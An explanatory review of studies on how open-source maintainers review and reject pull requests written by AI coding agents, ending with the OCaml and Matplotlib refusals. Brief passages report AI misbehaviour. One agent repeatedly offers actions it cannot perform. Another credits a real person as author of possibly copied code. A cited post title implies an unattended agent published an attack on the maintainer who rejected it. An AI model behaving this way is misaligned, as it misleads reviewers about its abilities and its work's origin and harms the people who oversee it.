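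A blind review of the same patches would show how closely FrontierCode's scores follow maintainers' decisions, but Lu and colleagues don't report one. The maintainers in METR's study disagreed with their own projects' past decisions on about a third of the human patches, so a fixed list of one maintainer's criteria may be stricter or more lenient than another reviewer.

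## What reviewers write in comments on agent-written changes

Projects often close agent pull requests without comment, but reviewers leave thousands of comments on changes that are still open. They ask for better documentation, simpler code, or reuse of the project's existing functions. However, AI tools wrote many of these comments, and projects eventually merge most of the changes that receive them, so the comments are weaker evidence of why changes are rejected than they seem.

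### People and AI tools as reviewers

Many projects use AI review tools, such as CodeRabbit, that comment on pull requests automatically. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) counted who had commented on the 33,596 agent pull requests in the AIDev subset. It found no recorded review on 61.4% of them. Of the 12,975 with a review, 58.8% were reviewed only by AI, 10.1% only by people, and 31.1% by both. People visibly took part in only 15.9% of all the pull requests.

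The 15.9% is probably too low, because Duma and colleagues appear to have used only one of AIDev's three tables of feedback. Their total of 39,122 comments exactly matches the size of one of them. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) used all three, which added 55,743 records of formal reviews and comments on specific lines. (This is a different team from the Watanabe and colleagues who studied Claude Code.) After bots and empty records were removed, the paper had feedback on 7,408 pull requests, or 22%. Reviewers may also have read some pull requests carefully and merged or closed them without commenting.

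Low human involvement isn't specific to agent pull requests. In projects with both kinds of pull request, people visibly took part in 30.1% of the agent ones and 30.8% of the human ones, but they commented less on the agents' work. Excluding commands to agents and other automated tools, Duma and colleagues' counts work out to an average of 0.43 human comments per agent pull request and 0.74 per human one.

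Commands to AI agents made up 25.9% of people's comments on agent pull requests in these projects, compared with 1.6% on human ones. The researchers call this steering, and contrast it with direct evaluation of the code. Their software labelled a comment as steering if it combined an agent's name with a verb such as "fix" or "update", so when a reviewer finds a bug and tells Copilot to fix it, the comment counts as steering even though the reviewer has inspected the code. "Thanks" counts as direct evaluation. The figures show that people address agents differently from human authors, but not that reviewers have stopped reading the code.

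Copilot now requires such commands. Since 5 August 2025, it has acted only on comments that tag it by name, according to *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (Sohail, Kurmantayev and colleagues, 2026). The study covers 7,581 pull requests that Copilot opened after that date in response to issues. In 42% of them, a developer asked Copilot to do more work, typically twice.

In one pull request to GitHub's gh-aw project, Copilot worked for 17 minutes before a developer asked it to change a test prompt. It worked for another 10 minutes, received a batch of comments on specific lines, and spent 10 more minutes responding to them. The project then merged the change.

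### The subjects of the comments

For *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code*, Haider and Zimmermann (2026) collected 19,450 inline comments (comments attached to specific lines of code) from 3,177 agent pull requests. They used software to group the comments by vocabulary, then used GPT-5 to help combine the groups into 12 themes. A smaller language model, Gemma 3, assigned each comment to one theme. It chose the same theme as a human annotator for 78.6% of 571 test comments (kappa 0.73).

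The table below gives the shares among the 19,007 comments that the model labelled successfully.

| Theme | Share of comments | Typical subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Features, logic and functional correctness | 38.5% | Implementation, choice of approach, helper functions |
| Refactoring | 14.0% | Unused, redundant or needlessly complex code |
| Documentation | 11.4% | Guides, changelogs, typos |
| Style | 10.3% | Names, indentation, consistency |
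| Undoing changes | 10.0% | Code or files that the agent should restore |
| Testing | About 5% | Assertions, expected behaviour |
| Dependencies and imports | 3.3% | Packages, modules |
| Security | 2.9% | Access tokens, permissions, SQL injection |
| Build and configuration | 2.5% | Build scripts, default settings |
| Performance | About 1% | Memory, speed |
| CI workflows | 0.6% | Automated checks, deployment |
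| Command-line tools | Under 1% | Commands, developer utilities |

The keywords for the largest theme include "approach", "pattern" and "helper", so the theme combines reports of bugs with requests to write working code another way. No theme covers only bugs, so the size of this one is not a count of functional defects.

Haider and Zimmermann don't print any of the comments, but other studies quote similar ones:

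- An agent changed the documentation of Phoenix, a tool for evaluating AI applications. The reviewer wanted it to give more prominence to the asynchronous version of a function, which was "the more common pattern", as Farrag reports.
- A reviewer of an agent's change to em, a note-taking app, asked it to use a function that the project already had. This is a typical refactoring request, although the model may have filed comments like it under the first theme.
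- Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, quote a style comment recommending Python's formatted strings over joining pieces of text with plus signs. They don't identify who wrote the code.

The testing and security examples here are invented. A reviewer concerned with testing might ask for the leap-year fix to include a test with the year 1900. A reviewer concerned with security might point out that the code inserts a user's text directly into a database query, which could let an attacker run their own commands (SQL injection).

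It is also unclear how many of the 19,007 comments came from people, because Haider and Zimmermann don't mention removing comments by AI review tools. Bots wrote 52,123 (55%) of the 94,865 feedback records that Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues started with. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) began with 9,403 review comments on accepted agent pull requests and kept 2,735 after dropping those that were trivial, not in English, or written by bots or people outside its sample.

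Including AI comments probably changes the mix of subjects. Zhong and colleagues sorted the opening comments of review conversations by type and found that over 95% of those by AI tools either suggested an improvement or reported a defect. When people opened a conversation about agent-written code, 17% of their comments asked about the code's purpose or the reasoning behind it. None of the 12 themes covers such questions, so the model had to label them as something else.

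### Comments on merged and rejected changes

Most inline comments on agent pull requests are not reasons for rejection. Among pull requests that had closed by the time of Haider and Zimmermann's study, 83% of the comments were on changes that projects later merged, after someone had addressed the request or dropped it. The 2,035 merged pull requests had 12,191 comments, and the 483 rejected ones had 2,558.

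Comment topics differed slightly between merged and rejected changes. Documentation accounted for 13.0% of comments on merged changes and 10.1% on rejected ones, while testing accounted for 5.4% and 6.5%, respectively. Security was the main theme in 3.1% of merged pull requests and 5.6% of rejected ones. This fits the idea that missing documentation is easier to fix than a security problem.

The evidence for that idea is weak, though. Projects merged 62 of the 89 pull requests with security as the main theme, so the security result is based on 27 rejections. Haider and Zimmermann also made many comparisons without adjusting for the number of tests.

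The changes that receive comments are also unrepresentative of agent-written changes as a whole. Projects merged 81% of the closed pull requests in this sample, compared with about 77% of all closed pull requests in the AIDev subset. Sohail and colleagues found a larger difference for Copilot, with projects merging 78% of the pull requests in which a developer had asked for more work and 62% of the others.

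*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 3,109 pull requests, with a merge rate of 68.4% when only people had reviewed the change and 45.2% when only AI tools had. Human review surely rescues some agent code, but the gap may also reflect which changes people choose to review, since they tend to comment on those they think are worth repairing.

Copilot's pull requests made up about 15% of the subset but received 57% of the 28,961 human comments that Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues kept. Codex's pull requests made up about two-thirds of the subset but received 12.5% of the comments. Averages over pull requests therefore mostly describe Codex, and averages over comments mostly describe Copilot.

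### Extra rounds of review

Zhong and colleagues report that people exchange 11.8% more comments when they review AI-written code than when they review human-written code. They studied 278,790 inline conversations from 300 projects between 2022 and November 2025. Each conversation is a thread of comments attached to one block of changed code.

The result compares 6,519 conversations that a person started about an agent's code with 116,874 that a person started about human code. The human-code conversations had an average of 1.76 comments. An increase of 11.8% gives

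1.76 × 1.118 ≈ 1.97

which is about one extra comment for every five conversations.

The count includes the agent's own replies, so the extra "rounds" may mostly be agents answering reviewers rather than reviewers having to repeat themselves. Among conversations that began with a suggested improvement, 75.3% of those about agent code had more than one comment, compared with 39.2% of those about human code. But the published averages imply that conversations with more than one comment had about 2.2 comments for agent code and 2.5 for human code. A human author can fix the problem without replying, whereas Copilot typically replies.

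Other differences between the two groups could also contribute. The human conversations go back to 2022, while the agents are much newer. Zhong and colleagues didn't match the changes by project, size or type of task. They identified the code's author from the account that opened the pull request, so code that Codex or Claude Code submitted through a developer's account would count as human-written.

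Questions about the purpose of a change start the longest conversations, and they made up 31% of opening comments on human code but only 17% on agent code. If reviewers had opened with the same mix of comments on both, the 11.8% gap might have been larger.

Some of the extra comments reflect wasted effort. In one conversation, the agent kept offering to do things it couldn't, such as opening a new pull request. The exasperated reviewer wished it had said so "before you offer to do something that you cannot do".

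### How agents describe their changes

Agents also write the descriptions that reviewers see first, each in a recognisable style. Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues measured 11 features of the 33,596 pull requests, including the length of the description, the number of files changed, and how often headings, lists and polite phrases appeared. Codex used headings and lists most. Copilot wrote long descriptions with many code blocks, and Cursor's descriptions were the most polite.

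| Agent | Merge rate | Median time until closed or merged | Human response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 82.6% | 0.02 hours | Few comments |
| Cursor | 65.2% | 0.90 hours | Largest share of negative comments |
| Claude Code | 59.0% | 1.95 hours | Longest comments, largest share of positive ones |
| Devin | 53.8% | 8.91 hours | Little engagement |
| Copilot | 43.0% | 13.0 hours | Most comments per pull request |

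The researchers associate well-structured descriptions with faster responses and decisions, and suggest that clear organisation may help reviewers understand a change. This explanation is plausible, but a comparison of five agents can't test it. The agent with the most structured descriptions also made smaller changes, which could also explain the faster responses.

The median Codex pull request was closed or merged in just over a minute, too fast for headings to have influenced reviewers much. Developers can inspect Codex's work before it reaches GitHub, so many had probably already decided to merge it. Cursor's politeness doesn't seem to have made reviewers friendlier, but its merge rate was still the second highest. A better test would be to give reviewers the same change with different descriptions.

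### Project knowledge in a four-word comment

The refactoring request from em shows how a reviewer can know something about a project that an agent missed. Farrag found it while measuring how often reviewers mention existing code outside the change.

The agent had edited `swapParent.ts`. Judging by the name, the code swaps an item in the user's notes with the item above it, so it has to find each item's parent. The reviewer's whole comment was "Use rootedParentOf util function."

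That function was in `rootedParentOf.ts`, in a different folder. The file existed before the agent started, and the agent's change didn't touch it. Judging by its name, the function appears to find an item's parent, even for top-level items, which have only the root of the notes above them.

To write those four words, the reviewer had to recognise that the project had already solved the agent's problem, remember the function's name, and know that it suited this case. The agent's version may have worked but, like the second leap-year function, it would have left the project with two pieces of code to keep consistent.

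The agent could have found `rootedParentOf` by searching the project, but it had no reason to look. The Phoenix comment involved knowledge that is harder to find. A search would have turned up either version of the function, but the reviewer knew which one people normally used, and an agent couldn't learn that from the function definitions alone.

AI review tools can also miss this kind of context. Zhong and colleagues describe one that warned that a missing prefix on a class name would make the build fail. A contributor replied that there was no problem because the project supplied the prefix elsewhere. Authors adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI reviewers and 56.5% of those from people. In a sample of unadopted AI suggestions, 28.7% were wrong.

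Reviewers fairly often point to existing code. Farrag's software classified 6.5% of 92,042 comments on agent pull requests as doing so. The software misses many such comments, and correcting for its estimated error rates would raise the share to roughly 9%. Unlike Haider and Zimmermann, Farrag excluded comments from bot accounts.

Human contributors need such pointers too. A tenfold increase in project size raised the odds of a pointer by about 40% for both agents and humans. This doesn't suggest that agents are much worse than people at finding their way around a large project.

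Agents may differ from human contributors more in what they retain. A person who learns about `rootedParentOf` in one review can remember it for the next change, but an agent starting a new task may need to be told again. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* describes developers repeatedly guiding agents towards conventions that the developers could have written into the agents' instructions.

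## What 239 reviewers say they need before reviewing an agent's change

Review comments come from people who have already decided a change is worth their time. Rahman and colleagues asked 239 reviewers how they make that decision when they believe AI wrote most of the change. Few ruled out such changes, but many wanted a clear purpose, a manageable size, and a person who understands the code and will look after it.

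Rahman and colleagues conclude that reviewers don't refuse changes simply because AI wrote them, but their survey shows only that few reviewers report doing so. Experiments that put different labels on the same code test the conclusion more directly. Recent experiments mostly support it, although none reproduces a maintainer's decision about an agent's pull request.

### Who answered

Rahman and colleagues wanted to survey reviewers who had probably seen AI-written pull requests. They collected 516 email addresses of people who had commented on reviews in AIDev projects, and another 3,357 from developers on 182 established open-source projects. They also posted the survey on LinkedIn.

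The survey analysis includes 239 of the 261 responses, from 31 countries. Of these respondents, 78.2% had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests and 49.4% had reviewed more than 40. More than half had developed software for over seven years.

The respondents are experienced, but they chose to take part. At most about 7% of the people on the email list replied to the invitation. Reviewers with strong opinions about AI code may have been more likely to respond, so the percentages describe these 239 people better than they describe reviewers in general.

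*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a second paper from the same survey, reports the answers about trust and approval. In both papers, a pull request counts as AI-written if the reviewer believes AI did most of the work, since reviewers can rarely tell who wrote each line.

### Reviewability and correctness

A correct change can still be hard to review, as the leap-year fix from the first section would be if its six lines were in a 3,000-line diff. Suppose instead that a contributor fixes the crash on 29 February, adds a test, and writes that they don't know how the project wants to treat dates before 1583. Their change is incomplete, but a maintainer can quickly understand it and answer the question.

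Rahman and colleagues call this second property reviewability. It matters because a reviewer has to decide whether to start a review before knowing if the code is correct, and finding out takes most of the effort. If the contributor leaves out the reason for the change, the evidence that it works or the name of someone responsible for it, the reviewer has to supply what's missing. Rahman and colleagues call this work "reviewability debt". They inferred it from what respondents wrote and didn't measure it in hours or defects.

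Agents make it harder to judge from appearances how reviewable a change is. A fluent description used to be some evidence that the author understood the change, because a person had to write it, but an agent can now write one for a change that nobody has read.

### Willingness to accept changes that pass CI

Rahman and colleagues listed eight types of change and told respondents to assume CI had passed. For each type, respondents rated how likely they were to accept the change without asking for more explanation, first if a person had written it and then if AI had. The table gives the share who answered "likely" or "very likely", and how many rated the AI version lower or higher than the human one.

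| Type of change | Would accept from a person | Would accept from AI | Rated AI lower | Rated AI higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% | 40.2% | 10.0% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% | 50.2% | 13.8% |
| Added tests | 79.5% | 61.5% | 33.9% | 16.3% |
| Refactoring said to leave behaviour unchanged | 52.3% | 19.7% | 61.1% | 8.8% |
| Performance | 23.0% | 12.1% | 54.0% | 9.6% |
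| Concurrent code | 12.1% | 11.3% | 49.0% | 6.3% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% | 17.2% | 4.6% |
| Complex new features | 11.7% | 7.5% | 39.7% | 7.5% |

Willingness to accept refactoring fell the most, both in percentage points and proportionally. It dropped by 62%, compared with 47% for performance changes and 15% for cleanup.

The likely reason is that tests can't fully check a claim that behaviour is unchanged, because they don't cover every case. Suppose an agent merges the date library's two leap-year functions into one and states that nothing else has changed. One of the old functions accepted the year 1500, but the new one rejects it. CI still passes if no test uses a year that early.

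About half of the respondents would take a person's word that a refactoring is safe. This is reasonable, since someone who restructures code by hand has to read it first. An agent can make the same claim without any person having checked it.

Trust matters less for other types of change. A reviewer can often confirm a cleanup by reading it. Almost nobody would accept security-sensitive code without an explanation, whoever wrote it, and 78.2% of respondents gave the human and AI versions the same rating.

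Respondents can also become more reluctant to accept a risky change without much effect on the percentage willing to accept it. For concurrent code, which does several things at once, that percentage was almost the same for the AI version. But 49.0% of respondents rated the AI version lower, mostly by moving from one answer below "likely" to a more reluctant one.

### Conditions for starting a review

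Respondents also chose from a list the conditions they apply before reviewing an AI-written change in detail. The three most common were passing CI or tests (66.5%), a clear description or purpose (56.9%), and evidence that a known human will maintain the code (41.8%). Only 19.2% said they use the same criteria whoever wrote the change, and 13.4% said they review AI-written changes last.

The main reasons for postponing or skipping a review were similar. Of the respondents, 64.9% would do so if a change had a vague or generic AI-generated description. Just over half (51.0%) would do so if a very large change wasn't divided into clear parts, and the same share would if tests for changed behaviour were missing. If the contributor had ignored earlier comments, 33.9% would postpone the review.

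These questions were only about AI-written changes, so the answers don't show which conditions are specific to AI. Most reviewers presumably want CI to pass on human changes too. Other questions in the survey covered both kinds of change, and Rahman and colleagues report the comparison:

| What respondents would do | Human-written change | AI-written change |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the review over missing or weak tests | 47.7% | 46.9% |
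| Pause over complicated logic they can't follow confidently | 44.8% | 46.4% |
| Pause because nobody clearly owns the change | 14.6% | 29.3% |
| Approve mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Approve mainly because they have reasoned through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Block approval while part of the change remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |

Unclear ownership stops twice as many reviewers when AI wrote the code as when a person did, while missing tests and difficult logic stop about as many in both cases. Respondents were also less willing to accept passing tests as sufficient evidence for AI-written code, and some wrote that AI-generated tests can be superficial. A test can repeat a wrong assumption in the code and still pass.

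Postponed reviews may account for some of the unexplained rejections on GitHub. A reviewer deterred by a vaguely described change of 2,000 lines might never comment on it. If the pull request closes after weeks of silence, annotators will record inactivity or no explanation, even though the size and the description were the reasons. Nakashima and colleagues labelled only 1.5% of agent rejections as too large, a figure that could be too low if reviewers postpone large changes without commenting. The survey can't show how often this happens.

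### Missing intent, ownership and mentoring

Respondents described in their own words how they communicate differently about AI-written changes, and 195 of the answers were specific enough to classify. The most common theme, found in 60.0% of these answers, was asking for proof that the code works, such as tests, logs or a local run. In 37.9%, reviewers had to reconstruct the purpose of a change or supply project context that the agent lacked.

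When a person's code looks odd, the reviewer can ask the author what they were trying to do. One respondent wrote that with AI-generated code "there's no author intent to appeal to", so they have to work out the code's purpose themselves. The person who gave the agent its task may know what they wanted but not why the code does it this way.

Reviewers therefore look for someone who can take responsibility for the code. When deciding how far to trust an AI-written change, 57.5% considered the expertise of the person who prompted the AI, and 32.3% considered the reputation of the tool. For AI-written changes, 33.9% of respondents counted a contributor's statement that they can explain and maintain the change among the most useful things to receive, compared with 16.3% for human-written changes. Demand for a named maintenance owner was about the same for both (12.6% and 13.8%), so reviewers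 seem to want more than a name.

In 27.7% of the answers about communication, respondents said they still explain their reasoning to human authors but have become blunter or write checklists when reviewing AI-written changes. Fewer described this as a deliberate change in how they work, with 12 of the 200 usable answers about new habits mentioning shorter, more procedural feedback.

The change makes sense if the comments go straight to an agent, which may not remember them for its next task. Of 128 usable answers about effort in review, 57.0% described putting more into a review when the contributor had visibly put more into the code change. One respondent complained that contributors treat the reviewer as "a human debugger to clean up after their bot".

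But code review is also meant to spread knowledge, and there is often a person behind the agent who could learn from it. A reviewer who sends that person a checklist saves time on this change but may see the same mistakes in the next one.

### Testing the claim about authorship

Rahman and colleagues write that reviewers' willingness to proceed depends on evidence, scope, ownership and risk, "not on AI authorship alone". Their comparison of the eight types of change doesn't test whether authorship leads to refusal. Respondents rated how likely they were to accept a change without further explanation, so a low rating could mean they would ask a question and then merge it.

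The comparison suggests that authorship makes some difference. Ratings fell for all eight types of change, even though the type was the same in both versions and CI had passed. Asked separately, 64.9% of respondents said they had less initial trust in the correctness of AI-written changes, 24.3% the same and 10.9% more.

The survey's design may have exaggerated these differences. Everyone answered the question about human changes before the one about AI changes, which encourages people to look for a contrast. The AI question also put more emphasis on the need for human explanation. Rahman and colleagues therefore describe the differences as upper bounds on the effect of authorship alone.

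The survey figures aren't strict upper bounds, because other errors could make them too low. For example, a reviewer who closes AI-written changes unread may not want to admit it in a survey about fairness. Only 12.6% of respondents said they would close a newcomer's pull request because it looked like unmodified AI output, although Rahman and colleagues note that closing pull requests aggressively is the most common countermeasure in projects' AI policies.

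The survey is good evidence that many reviewers have reasons besides authorship and can state them, but weak evidence of how they would treat a particular change. To test that, researchers need to show reviewers the same code with different authorship labels.

### Experiments that change the label

The largest such experiment on code review found no penalty for using AI. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, showed the same four pieces of code to 447 engineers at Microsoft. For each piece, they randomly chose whether the accompanying message stated that AI had or hadn't helped generate the code.

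Engineers rated the authors' competence almost equally under both labels. The difference was −0.07 standard deviations, which could easily be chance, and the labels had no detectable effect on ratings of the code either.

An earlier experiment by Gai and colleagues at a large Chinese technology company found a penalty of −0.31 standard deviations. The Microsoft results rule out a penalty of that size among the Microsoft engineers studied. The two studies may still be compatible, because the penalty at the Chinese company was −0.46 among reviewers who hadn't adopted AI themselves and −0.02 among those who had, and 97.8% of the Microsoft participants used AI to write code.

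Some of the Microsoft engineers may have missed the disclosure, which was one sentence in a short message. Butler and colleagues didn't check this directly, but at least some engineers noticed, since 28 of 238 optional written responses about code with the AI label mentioned AI, compared with 7 of 236 about the rest.

The experiment also provides little evidence about agents that work mostly alone, because the label described a human author who had used AI as a tool, so there was still a person to hold responsible. Participants rated the code and its author but didn't decide whether to merge anything.

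According to Rahman and colleagues, two experiments measured whether reviewers accepted changes. In one, Huang and colleagues recorded the brain activity and eye movements of 37 students reviewing code that supposedly came from a man, a woman or a machine. The students accepted somewhat fewer of the changes labeled as coming from a machine. The study was from 2020, before the current kind of coding agent existed, and the supposed machine was an automated repair tool.

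More recently, Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept a small revision labeled as either human or AI, and found no statistically supported effect of the label. Developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex, so reviewers can be too trusting as well as too suspicious.

Labelling code as AI-generated seems to affect how people read it more consistently than what they decide about it. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners reviewing four Python files. People had written all the code before October 2021. The researchers planted some faults in it and labelled certain passages as the output of a fictional AI tool, varying which participants saw the labels.

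Participants spent longer looking at a passage when it had the AI label. For one 25-line passage, they spent about 15 seconds, or 60%, longer. The typical distance of their eye movements didn't change, which the researchers take to mean that participants were no more thorough.

Some of the extra time may have come from the label's contents rather than suspicion, because the label included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. Fourteen participants reported using the prompt in their review, for example to check the code against it. The researchers didn't measure whether the extra time helped anyone find the planted faults.

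A smaller study by Tang and colleagues suggests that it might. When told that an AI model had written some code, participants put more effort into certain kinds of checking and did better on some measures of performance. The study had only 28 participants, and they were repairing code rather than deciding whether to merge it.

Evidence from real projects also suggests that reviewers look more closely at AI-generated code but don't widely refuse it. *The AI Attribution Paradox* (2025) found that code openly credited to AI received slightly more questions and comments, with little sign of hostility. The comparison didn't control for differences in the code, which could explain the extra questions.

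### Reasonable suspicion or bias

One view is that AI authorship is a reasonable sign that nobody understands the change. A person who writes code by hand has to make at least some of the decisions in it, but someone can submit an agent's code without making any, and the reviewer can't tell from the diff whether they did. One participant in the study by Khojah and colleagues, a game developer, said that strangely complex code from a person made them think "there's probably a reason behind it", while the same code from an AI just looked strange to them.

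There is also some reason to expect more faults in AI-written code, so reviewers' greater caution wasn't simply prejudice. In METR's blind review, maintainers accepted a smaller share of the AI patches that passed the tests than of the human patches, though the difference may be smaller for newer models.

The opposing view is that the label makes reviewers undervalue good code. If two identical changes come with the same evidence, there is no technical reason to hold one longer. Rahman and colleagues themselves warn that demanding extra checks on every AI-written change, whatever its evidence, could waste effort and disadvantage work that somebody has already validated.

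The results from the Chinese company give this view some support. If the penalty reflected real knowledge of AI's faults, the reviewers who use AI should have applied it too, and they didn't. But people who use AI may trust it too much. Perry and colleagues found that participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more confident that it was secure. The lack of a penalty among AI users therefore doesn't prove that the non-users were biased.

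Both views can be partly right, because a sign can be informative on average and still mislead in many cases. Suppose nine in ten people who write a change by hand can explain it, but only five in ten who submit an agent's change can. A reviewer then has good reason to be more cautious about agents' changes, but refusing them all would turn away the half of submitters who could have explained their code. Asking submitters a question would separate the two groups and wrongly turn away far fewer people.

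The disagreement is about whether a convincing explanation should remove most of the penalty for AI authorship. It should if reviewers treat authorship only as a sign of missing understanding, but the penalty should remain if they are biased.

The survey has evidence for each possibility. Of the answers on communication, 24.6% described similar standards, or even efficient reviews, when a trusted person vouched for the AI's code. However, 70.9% of respondents would ask a human author to clarify complicated logic, while only 50.0% would ask the person who prompted an AI. Some may expect that person not to know the answer, and others may not care what they say. Varying both the label and the quality of the contributor's explanation would help settle the question, but none of these experiments did so.

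### The position of newcomers

Newcomers have the most to lose from a wrong guess because they have no track record to offset it. For human-written changes, 77.9% of respondents said the author's track record affected their initial trust.

Rahman and colleagues asked respondents how they handle newcomers who seem to have sent an AI-written change with little interest in the project. Only 16.7% said they give these changes no special treatment. Most (55.6%) would ask the contributor to show that they understand the change before the review, 38.1% would want them to discuss the issue first, and 33.1% would apply a stricter quality standard than they use for established contributors.

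Respondents cared more about a newcomer's conduct during the review than about their reputation. 82.4% rated a professional response to initial feedback as highly or extremely influential, and 81.2% said the same of good evidence of testing. Only 23.4% rated an active GitHub profile that highly, and 21.3% a promise to contribute more. This gives newcomers a chance, since they can answer questions and run tests on their first day.

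A stricter standard for the same code is harder to defend. The Microsoft experiment suggests that reviewers already apply one to junior colleagues, perhaps without noticing. Butler and colleagues randomly described each author as either a Level 1 or a Principal engineer, and participants rated the code about 0.15 standard deviations lower when they thought a junior engineer had written it. The AI label made no detectable difference. A junior employee differs from a stranger to an open-source project, but both depend on reviewers who know little about them.

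Reviewers who treat suspected AI code differently will also do so to some people who wrote their own. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2024 laboratory study which found that developers are unreliable at recognising AI-written code without help. An inexperienced programmer's unusual code could easily arouse suspicion. People who disclose their use of AI may also face extra questions that others avoid by hiding it and writing in a familiar style.

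Occasional contributors already seem to be having less success. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of 294 repositories by Afroz and colleagues, who estimated that AI-generated contributions coincided with an 18% fall in one-time contributors' merge rate, compared with the rate expected otherwise. Stricter reviewers or more poor submissions could have caused this. Reviewers can filter out contributors who don't understand their code by asking every newcomer to explain their change, without having to guess whether AI wrote it.

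## Open-source projects that refuse or restrict AI-written contributions

Asking newcomers to explain their code leaves the decision to each reviewer. Some projects have instead written rules for all AI-assisted contributions, and a few don't accept them at all. Two refusals in the winter of 2025–26 illustrate most of the reasons for rejecting such contributions. Maintainers of the OCaml programming language turned down more than 13,000 lines of AI-written compiler code, and maintainers of Matplotlib, a Python plotting library, turned down a small speed-up from an autonomous agent. Neither team cited broken code as its reason when it closed the pull request.

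### A debugger for OCaml

A debugger needs a map from machine code back to source code to let a programmer pause a program and inspect its variables. DWARF is a standard format for such maps. Joel Reymont, who uses OCaml but isn't a compiler developer by trade, couldn't debug his programs on a Mac because the compiler didn't supply this information.

Reymont directed Claude Code for several days while it wrote the missing support for native debugging on macOS. OpenAI's Codex reviewed the code and wrote roughly the last tenth of it when Claude kept getting stuck. Reymont announced the work on the OCaml forum in *Native debugging for macOS (written by Claude, mostly)*. By his account, all the tests passed and the debugger worked, although it still displayed some types of data in the wrong form. He hadn't written any of the code, but he could follow it, and he asked people to bring any problems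 to him.

So there was a person willing to answer for the change, which many reviewers ask for. Gabriel Scherer, an OCaml maintainer, closed the pull request anyway. 21CTO's *Why OCaml Maintainers Rejected a 13,000‑Line AI‑Generated Pull Request* summarises his reasons:

- Review cost: the change was enormous, and OCaml has long had too few reviewers.
- Maintenance: somebody would have to look after the code for years, and no maintainer was willing to take on the work.
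- Design: Reymont had submitted the feature without a prior discussion of its design.
- Parallel work: the developers of OxCaml, a version of OCaml from the trading firm Jane Street, already had DWARF support, though it wasn't ready to move into OCaml itself.
- Copyright: the AI had named a real person as an author of the new files.

The first four reasons would apply equally if someone had spent a year writing the same code by hand. But that person would probably have talked to the maintainers long before reaching 13,000 lines, to avoid wasting a year's work. Reymont risked only a few days of supervision, so he had less reason to ask first whether they would accept the code.

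Reymont quotes a participant in the discussion who explained that the difficulty had always been finding an approach "that maintainers agree comes at a reasonable maintenance burden". The agents sped up writing the code, but a lack of code hadn't held the feature back.

Reymont, whose OCaml debugger was refused, came to a similar view. He had met the same reaction in several projects, where people wanted discussion and agreement before anyone submitted an implementation. He finds agents most efficient when he gives them a whole task and little further input, and he considers the two ways of working incompatible. He decided to have AI write him a new Lisp compiler instead, which requires nobody's agreement. He could still use his debugger, since anyone can keep a private version of open-source code, but other people wouldn't maintain it for him.

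### Copyright and the origin of the code

The person named in the new files was Mark Shinwell of Jane Street, an OxCaml contributor. When someone asked why his name was there, Reymont replied, "Beats me. AI decided to do so and I didn't question it" (reposted from the thread by stein, 2025). Reymont couldn't explain where the code came from, though he may well have understood how it worked.

Tim McGilchrist, an OCaml contributor, noted that many of the files appeared to copy OxCaml's work. A reply to Reymont's announcement made the same complaint and pointed out that even the missing features matched. Reymont had an AI model compare the two versions, and it reported substantial differences. (21CTO writes that Shinwell put the question to the AI, which conflicts with Reymont's own account.)

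None of this settles whether the agent copied anything. An AI model's opinion of AI-written code is weak evidence, but so are the shared gaps, since two teams could easily put off the same difficult parts. Somebody would have to compare the files by hand, which would lengthen a review that nobody had time for. Copied code could still be acceptable, because open-source licences generally allow copying, but they usually require credit to the original authors.

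OpenBSD, an operating system, faced a copyright problem with AI-written code for ext4, a file system common on Linux. A project needs the copyright holder's permission before it distributes code. According to LWN, Theo de Raadt, who leads OpenBSD, argued that the legal community doesn't accept that a person who "merely directed the AI" holds the copyright in its output. In his view, the AI and the company behind it can't hold it either. If he is right, nobody can give OpenBSD permission to combine the code with its own and redistribute it.

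A project can rarely be sure that AI-written code is wholly free of copyright, although code that is seems to need no permission. The person using the agent may have edited parts of the code, courts in different countries may disagree, and the agent may have reproduced somebody else's work. Damien Miller, another OpenBSD developer, thought the ext4 code clearly drew heavily on an existing work.

De Raadt's objection is legal and unrelated to code quality, so better coding agents wouldn't remove it, though a court ruling or a new law could. Most projects with an AI policy allow AI-assisted code, so his position appears to be a minority one, although a project can allow such code without having resolved the legal question.

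### A speed-up for Matplotlib

Matplotlib's maintainers label some small tasks "good first issue" to give new contributors an easy way into the project. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, found a possible speed-up, measured it and described the solution in one of these issues. He writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that this took him longer than making the change himself would have.

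On 10 February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted the change. It ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people leave AI agents working unattended. According to Longterm Wiki's *OpenClaw Matplotlib Incident (2026)* (2026), the agent replaced one array function with another in three files and reported that this cut the operation's time by 36%, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds.

Shambaugh closed the pull request because the agent's own website identified it as an AI agent and the issue was for people. The maintainers gave three reasons in all:

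- Project rules: Matplotlib requires human involvement in new code. Tim Hoffmann, another maintainer, explained that the project expects the person who runs an agent to review its code.
- Review cost: Fuqua, in *agentic smack down*, quotes Hoffmann's point that "Agents change the cost balance between generating and reviewing code."
- Work reserved for newcomers: the issue existed so that somebody could learn from it.

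The third reason is the hardest for a better agent to overcome. If the agent's owner had read the three files carefully, that would have met the rule and reduced the work of reviewing, but no newcomer would have learned anything. A finished patch was worth little to Shambaugh because he could have made the change in less time than he spent describing it. However, this reason justifies refusing agents only on issues reserved for newcomers, and most issues aren't reserved.

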